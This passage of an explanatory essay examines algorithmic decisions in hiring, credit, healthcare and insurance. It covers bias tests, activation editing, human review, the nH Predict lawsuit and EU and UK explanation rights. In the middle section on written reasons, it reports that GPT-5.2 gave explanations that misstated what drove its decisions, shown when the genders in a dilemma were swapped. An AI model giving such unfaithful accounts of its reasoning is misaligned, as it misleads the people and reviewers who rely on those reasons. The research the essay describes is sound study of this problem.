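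They corrected for it in 7,909 decisions by four models on hiring, loans and medical triage. Most results gave no clear evidence of bias. A small effect remained in four of the hiring tests, where names associated with white men scored lowest. Results differ so much between prompts and tasks that an agency would need to test its own system with its own instructions.

### Reading a model's internal activity

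As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who have access to these can look for an influence that the written reasons omit. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. They averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as applicants with names associated with Black and white people, and used the difference to find a direction *u* that separated them. They then changed each set of activations *v* to

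*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if the groups average 2 and 6, the edit sets every applicant's position to 4 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

In four open models, this reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, which would stay on a résumé after the name was removed. But it lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

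The success of the edit is good evidence that the models were using information related to race and gender, regardless of their stated reasoning. But the researchers had to choose those attributes in advance and tested only two racial groups and two genders, so the method does not list everything that influenced a decision. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a model through a supplier may not have. The VA could not have learned from even a complete account of the activations that hospitals need internet access.

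### Written reasons and bare scores

An applicant can check a written reason against the facts, but a score of 0.71 gives her little to dispute. This is a strong argument for requiring reasons, and the VA review supports it. Anyone who knew the ceiling-lift contract could see that the model's justification rested on a false assumption. A reviewer given only the label "munchable" would have had no stated reasoning to start from. Reviewers could find this error whether or not the justification was faithful, because they could check its factual claims against the contract.

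Reasons also contain some information about how a model will treat other people. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them about people such as patients, employees and bank customers. Other language models tried to predict each model's decision on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers measured the benefit as

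(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 84 per cent with them, the explanations have provided 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20 per cent of the possible improvement. The models' explanations provided 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. They were also more useful than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge.

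However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, although people who had read only the first explanation would have expected it to do nothing.

Asking for reasons can change the decision too. In one of Karvonen and Marks' tests, three models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The differences disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the researchers told them to be highly selective.

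A written reason is therefore more useful than a bare score from an equally opaque model, if someone checks it. It is not clearly better than a score from a published formula, because anyone can recalculate that score and get the same result. An agency that uses a language model should keep the full reasoning, the instruction and the exact version of the model, so that others can repeat the decision with one detail changed.

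An applicant could learn little by repeating her own case in this way. A difference of 3.7 percentage points affects about one application in 27, so she could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for bias, or miss a real bias. The agency or a regulator would have to test thousands of applications to find an effect of that size.

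## Human review and the right to contest a decision

Organisations that allocate resources by algorithm usually have a member of staff check the output and let people challenge decisions they disagree with. Arkansas had both safeguards when it cut people's home care, but the nurses who visited recipients had no power to change the hours, and people who appealed could not find out what had gone wrong.

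### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers read the file properly in half of all cases. When they do so in a case the tool got wrong, they notice the mistake 40 per cent of the time, and they correct three quarters of the mistakes they notice. They therefore correct 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 15, of the 100 mistakes.

These fractions depend on working conditions. Reviewers can read files properly only if they have time. To notice a mistake, they need information from outside the tool, such as their own examination of a patient, because someone who sees only a score and its inputs can do little more than repeat the calculation. To change a result, they need authority, and they will rarely use it if managers hold disagreeing with the tool against them. Even reviewers who noticed every mistake in the files they read would correct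 only 37 or 38 of the 100 unless the other conditions improved too.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that staff had little time and feared their superiors' reaction. A tool that was nearly always right would also lead to few changes, so the low rate alone does not prove that staff reviewed cases carelessly.

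Reviewers can also spoil results that were right. If they wrongly change 2 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, they create 18 mistakes while correcting 15. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right ones that they spoil. This gets harder as the tool improves. If only 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers still correct 15 per cent of those, they can afford to spoil no more than about one correct recommendation in 660. An agency might still accept more mistakes overall if reviewers prevent the most harmful kind, such as wrongly refusing someone care.

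### Whether reviewers catch errors

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. For each one, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. These ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
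|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images and faced no penalty for disagreeing with the tool, yet even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when its suggestion was wrong. Independent information evidently does not help much if people see the tool's answer before forming their own.

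Explanations did little to solve this problem in another 2023 experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA*. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model came with images highlighting what it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could have been due to chance.

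Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected mistreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with the scores they should have seen. In their 2020 study, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff had heard the caller's account and could consult records themselves, so they had grounds for doubting a score.

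Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants in the third did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had just made them more alert to discrimination.

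In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen results where they were worse. This supports asking reviewers to apply knowledge the tool lacks instead of having them redo its prediction.

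An agency can also ask reviewers to make their own decision before they see the tool's recommendation. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs that made participants think before accepting a recommendation. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Such designs also take time, which a busy agency may have introduced the tool to save.

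### nH Predict and the length of nursing care

UnitedHealthcare sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US public insurance for older people. Since July 2019, a company called naviHealth has managed some of the care plan members receive after leaving hospital, including stays in skilled nursing facilities. The company uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient's stay will last by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

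A forecast like this can help a family prepare for someone's return home, but it is a doubtful measure of how much care a patient needs. The records show when earlier patients left, and some may have left because their insurer stopped paying. If so, using the forecast to decide how long similar patients should stay would base new decisions partly on those refusals.

The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that the forecast had nearly become a limit. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), internal documents showed a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

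For a 20-day prediction, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of a coordinator's cases, it would leave little room for exceptions. A coordinator with 20 such patients would have 400 predicted days and an allowance of four more. If one patient needed an extra fortnight, ten of those days would have to be cut from other patients' stays. Meeting the target would also make the tool look accurate, since stays would match the predictions whether or not patients were ready to leave.

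The lawsuit began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that he had the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover his services after the refusal. It denies nearly all the other allegations.

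UnitedHealth Group says doctors make every refusal. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who, according to the company, apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide, so a patient can still be ill and not qualify.

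Even on this account, the forecast may affect who loses coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary. If the tool predicts 18 days for one patient and 30 for another, the first may be reviewed earlier, and so could be refused coverage earlier, although no doctor has looked at the prediction. The company replies that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

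No court has decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves for later in the case whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after hospital had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and the tool. This finding does not show that the tool caused the rise, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software.

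The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate is weaker still. Potter explains that the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appeals succeeded but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 people were refused care, 20 would appeal and 18 would succeed. Those who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so the error rate among the other 9,980 could be much lower. But if only 5 per cent of them had good grounds, the appeals process would have failed to help 499 people.

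In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern contract documents in which the company said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how naviHealth rewarded its coordinators. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company needed an extra month because some of the records were nearly nine years old.

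The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. In September 2026, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so these deadlines may now be later.

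### Rules against letting the algorithm decide alone

In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would stay, but could not end coverage based on that prediction alone. States have taken a similar approach to the insurance they regulate. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed such laws in 2026. Washington's law took effect in June, Iowa's in July and Alabama's in October. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's in January 2028. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the laws it compares share the principle that an insurer may use AI to assist its work but not as the sole basis for refusing care.

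An insurer can satisfy such a rule without giving a reviewer enough time to think. In a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the lawsuit, and under the U.S. District Court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) it has until 23 December 2026 to oppose the plaintiffs' request to make the case a class action.

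Some states require more. Washington allows only doctors and other licensed professionals to refuse prior approval on medical grounds, and PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that they must consider each patient's clinical history. That should give reviewers information beyond the tool's output. Arizona requires a health care provider to review each request independently before the insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). But staff can't easily review requests independently if managers expect them to agree with a prediction, and a ban on relying solely on AI does not prevent managers from expecting this.

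These state laws might not have helped Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* describes an executive order of December 2025 in which President Trump also sought to override most state regulation of AI. The seven states passed their laws after he signed it.

### Explanation rights in the EU

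The EU's GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When it permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, though for years lawyers disagreed about how much information this covered.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit company had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could instead explain how different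 data would have changed the result.

A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. It cannot simply refuse, as Idaho did when people asked for its care-budget formula. But the ruling accepts counterfactual explanations, which describe how a change in the person's data would have changed the result, and the company can choose which change to mention. The ruling also does not require the company to show that its score measures the right thing.

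Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision, such as a mistake in their records or a disagreement between equally good models. The right to evidence of mistakes is easier to use, because the GDPR lets people see and correct their data, while few applicants would know that the other models existed.

The EU rules on automated decisions can still apply when an official is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

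Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The Act's high-risk uses include eligibility for public benefits and healthcare services, credit scoring and health insurance pricing. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

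These protections are only partly in effect. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delayed duties include assigning oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and making them aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so people may struggle to use it until the rules that define and govern those systems take effect.

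### When an official signs the recommendation

Parliament amended the UK's version of the GDPR in 2025. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required four safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The person affected must be given information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

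The safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Suppose a council's software recommends refusing a family emergency housing support. The family has all four rights if the software sends the refusal itself, but none of them under Article 22C if an official reads the file for ten minutes, finds the recommendation plausible and signs it, even though the score is the same and may have determined the outcome.

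An official who signs without looking is not meaningfully involved, so the council could not avoid the rule that way. The gap concerns officials who look but rely heavily on the recommendation, as most of the radiologists did. The family may also not know how the official reached the decision, so they may be unable to tell whether Article 22C applies. They can still use other routes, such as any appeal that housing law provides, but they may not learn from these what the software did.

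Huq argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of the gap. The rule requires a public authority to ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with plans to replace its grammar schools. He thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers were refusing to help, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them.

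In Huq's view, an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The housing official would need some reason to believe that the score measures need for emergency support and works for families like this one.

The duty is modest in practice. The authority decides how far to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes. Under either standard, the family would probably need a lawyer to find out what the official had asked.

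### Whether people are owed an explanation

These laws assume that people have a claim to know why an institution decided against them. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher, gave an influential defence of this claim in 2022. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an important interest in being able to plan around the decisions institutions make about them, and to object when those decisions are wrong. She calls this informed self-advocacy.
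2. They cannot do either without knowing the rules and how the institution applied them.
3. The interest is important enough to justify the cost to institutions of explaining themselves.
4. Institutions therefore owe people explanations.

Kyle Behm applied for service jobs and failed the employers' personality tests. He had bipolar disorder, but reports from earlier jobs indicated that it had not affected his work. Once he knew that the tests had led to his rejection, he had something specific to challenge.

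Huang and Grote point out that someone who wants to do better next time needs to know about things she can change, such as her work experience, but to overturn a decision she may need to know about things she cannot change, such as her race or age. Advice on how to improve also assumes that the first decision was right. An employer could tell Behm to get more experience, which might be good advice, without admitting that the personality test was the problem.

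In *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that people generally have such a right. Huang and Grote place them among critics who think the right would demand far more transparency than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that they are effective. On this view, demanding more of an algorithm creates a double standard, and institutions might reject a better method because it is harder to explain.

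Other critics, including Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo, question the second premise. Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the statistical skill and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation properly. An explanation does little to help people advocate for themselves if they cannot use it.

The objection that software is held to a higher standard than human officials is persuasive against a demand for every detail of a model. It is weaker against a demand for the reasons in an ordinary refusal letter, which public bodies often have to give when a person decides. The federal judge in Arkansas required the state to say more about why it was cutting care, but did not ask it to explain the formula in general. If human officials give poor reasons, that could equally be an argument for expecting more of them. People can also question a caseworker during a meeting,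 and may need a written explanation once software has replaced that conversation.

In the medicine example, patients accept an unexplained drug because someone tested whether it improves health, the outcome they care about. Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right, an agency that will not explain individual scores can reasonably be expected to show similar evidence that its scores track need. For the sick patients whom the US care-management software left out, such evidence would have been more useful than an accurate account of their predicted costs.

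### Appeals and the objective

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be correct, which helps show what an individual appeal can fix. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches whether the person really has the property that matters to the decision-maker. It is *epistemically correct* if it follows from applying the organisation's chosen cutoff to the true probability that someone with this person's actual income, diagnoses or other relevant details has that property. A mistake in the person's record can therefore make a decision epistemically wrong. A refusal can be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, because decisions based on even a perfectly calculated probability will be wrong for some people.

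Whether a refusal can be appealed then depends on what *y* stands for. If *y* means high future costs, a care programme's refusal of a seriously ill patient whose costs stay low can be correct in both senses, which leaves her no grounds for appeal. If *y* means serious illness, the refusal is normatively wrong. An appeal can therefore correct a target mismatch for one person if the organisation has committed itself to an aim that its target variable does not capture. If the aim itself is the problem, as with a programme that openly exists to save money, the patient would have to challenge it politically or on other legal grounds.

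Where places are limited, a patient who wins an appeal may take someone else's place. The person displaced would probably be the one just above the cutoff, who may also be sicker than their low spending suggests. Unless the hospital adds places or changes the ranking, appeals will move help towards people who appeal, who are not necessarily the neediest.

Most people do not appeal a refusal. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. That is roughly 307,000 refusals overturned and 2.8 million never challenged. If one in five of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, the appeals process missed nearly twice as many mistakes as it corrected.

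Repeated successful appeals can reveal a bad objective if someone has to act on the pattern. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each decision settled only one person's debt, and Robodebt continued. An agency could adopt a rule that when an appeal succeeds for a reason that might apply to others, it must find those people in its records and reopen their cases. In Arkansas, such a rule would have meant restoring care to everyone affected by the cerebral palsy error, including those who had never appealed.

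Regulators can also look for patterns in refusals. Maryland's insurers must report every quarter whether they used AI or another software tool in decisions to refuse care, according to the American Medical Association, and the state can inspect and audit the tools. Regulators could use the reports to check whether refusals rise after an insurer introduces a tool, but they would need an audit that included data on patients' health to determine whether the refusals were wrong.

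Courts have sometimes gone beyond individual cases, as when a South African judge struck down the rules behind the bank and database checks. Huq's version of the duty to inquire would also let one applicant ask whether a system was suitable in the first place. But a court considers only the legal questions raised in a case. If the nH Predict plaintiffs win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinicians would make the decisions. The company might be able to comply by giving its doctors a larger role while coordinators kept using the same forecasts to schedule reviews. The court has already ruled that UnitedHealth need not disclose the tool's data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because they are not relevant to the contract claims. An independent expert would need that material to judge whether the predicted length of a stay is a sound guide to how long a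 patient needs care.
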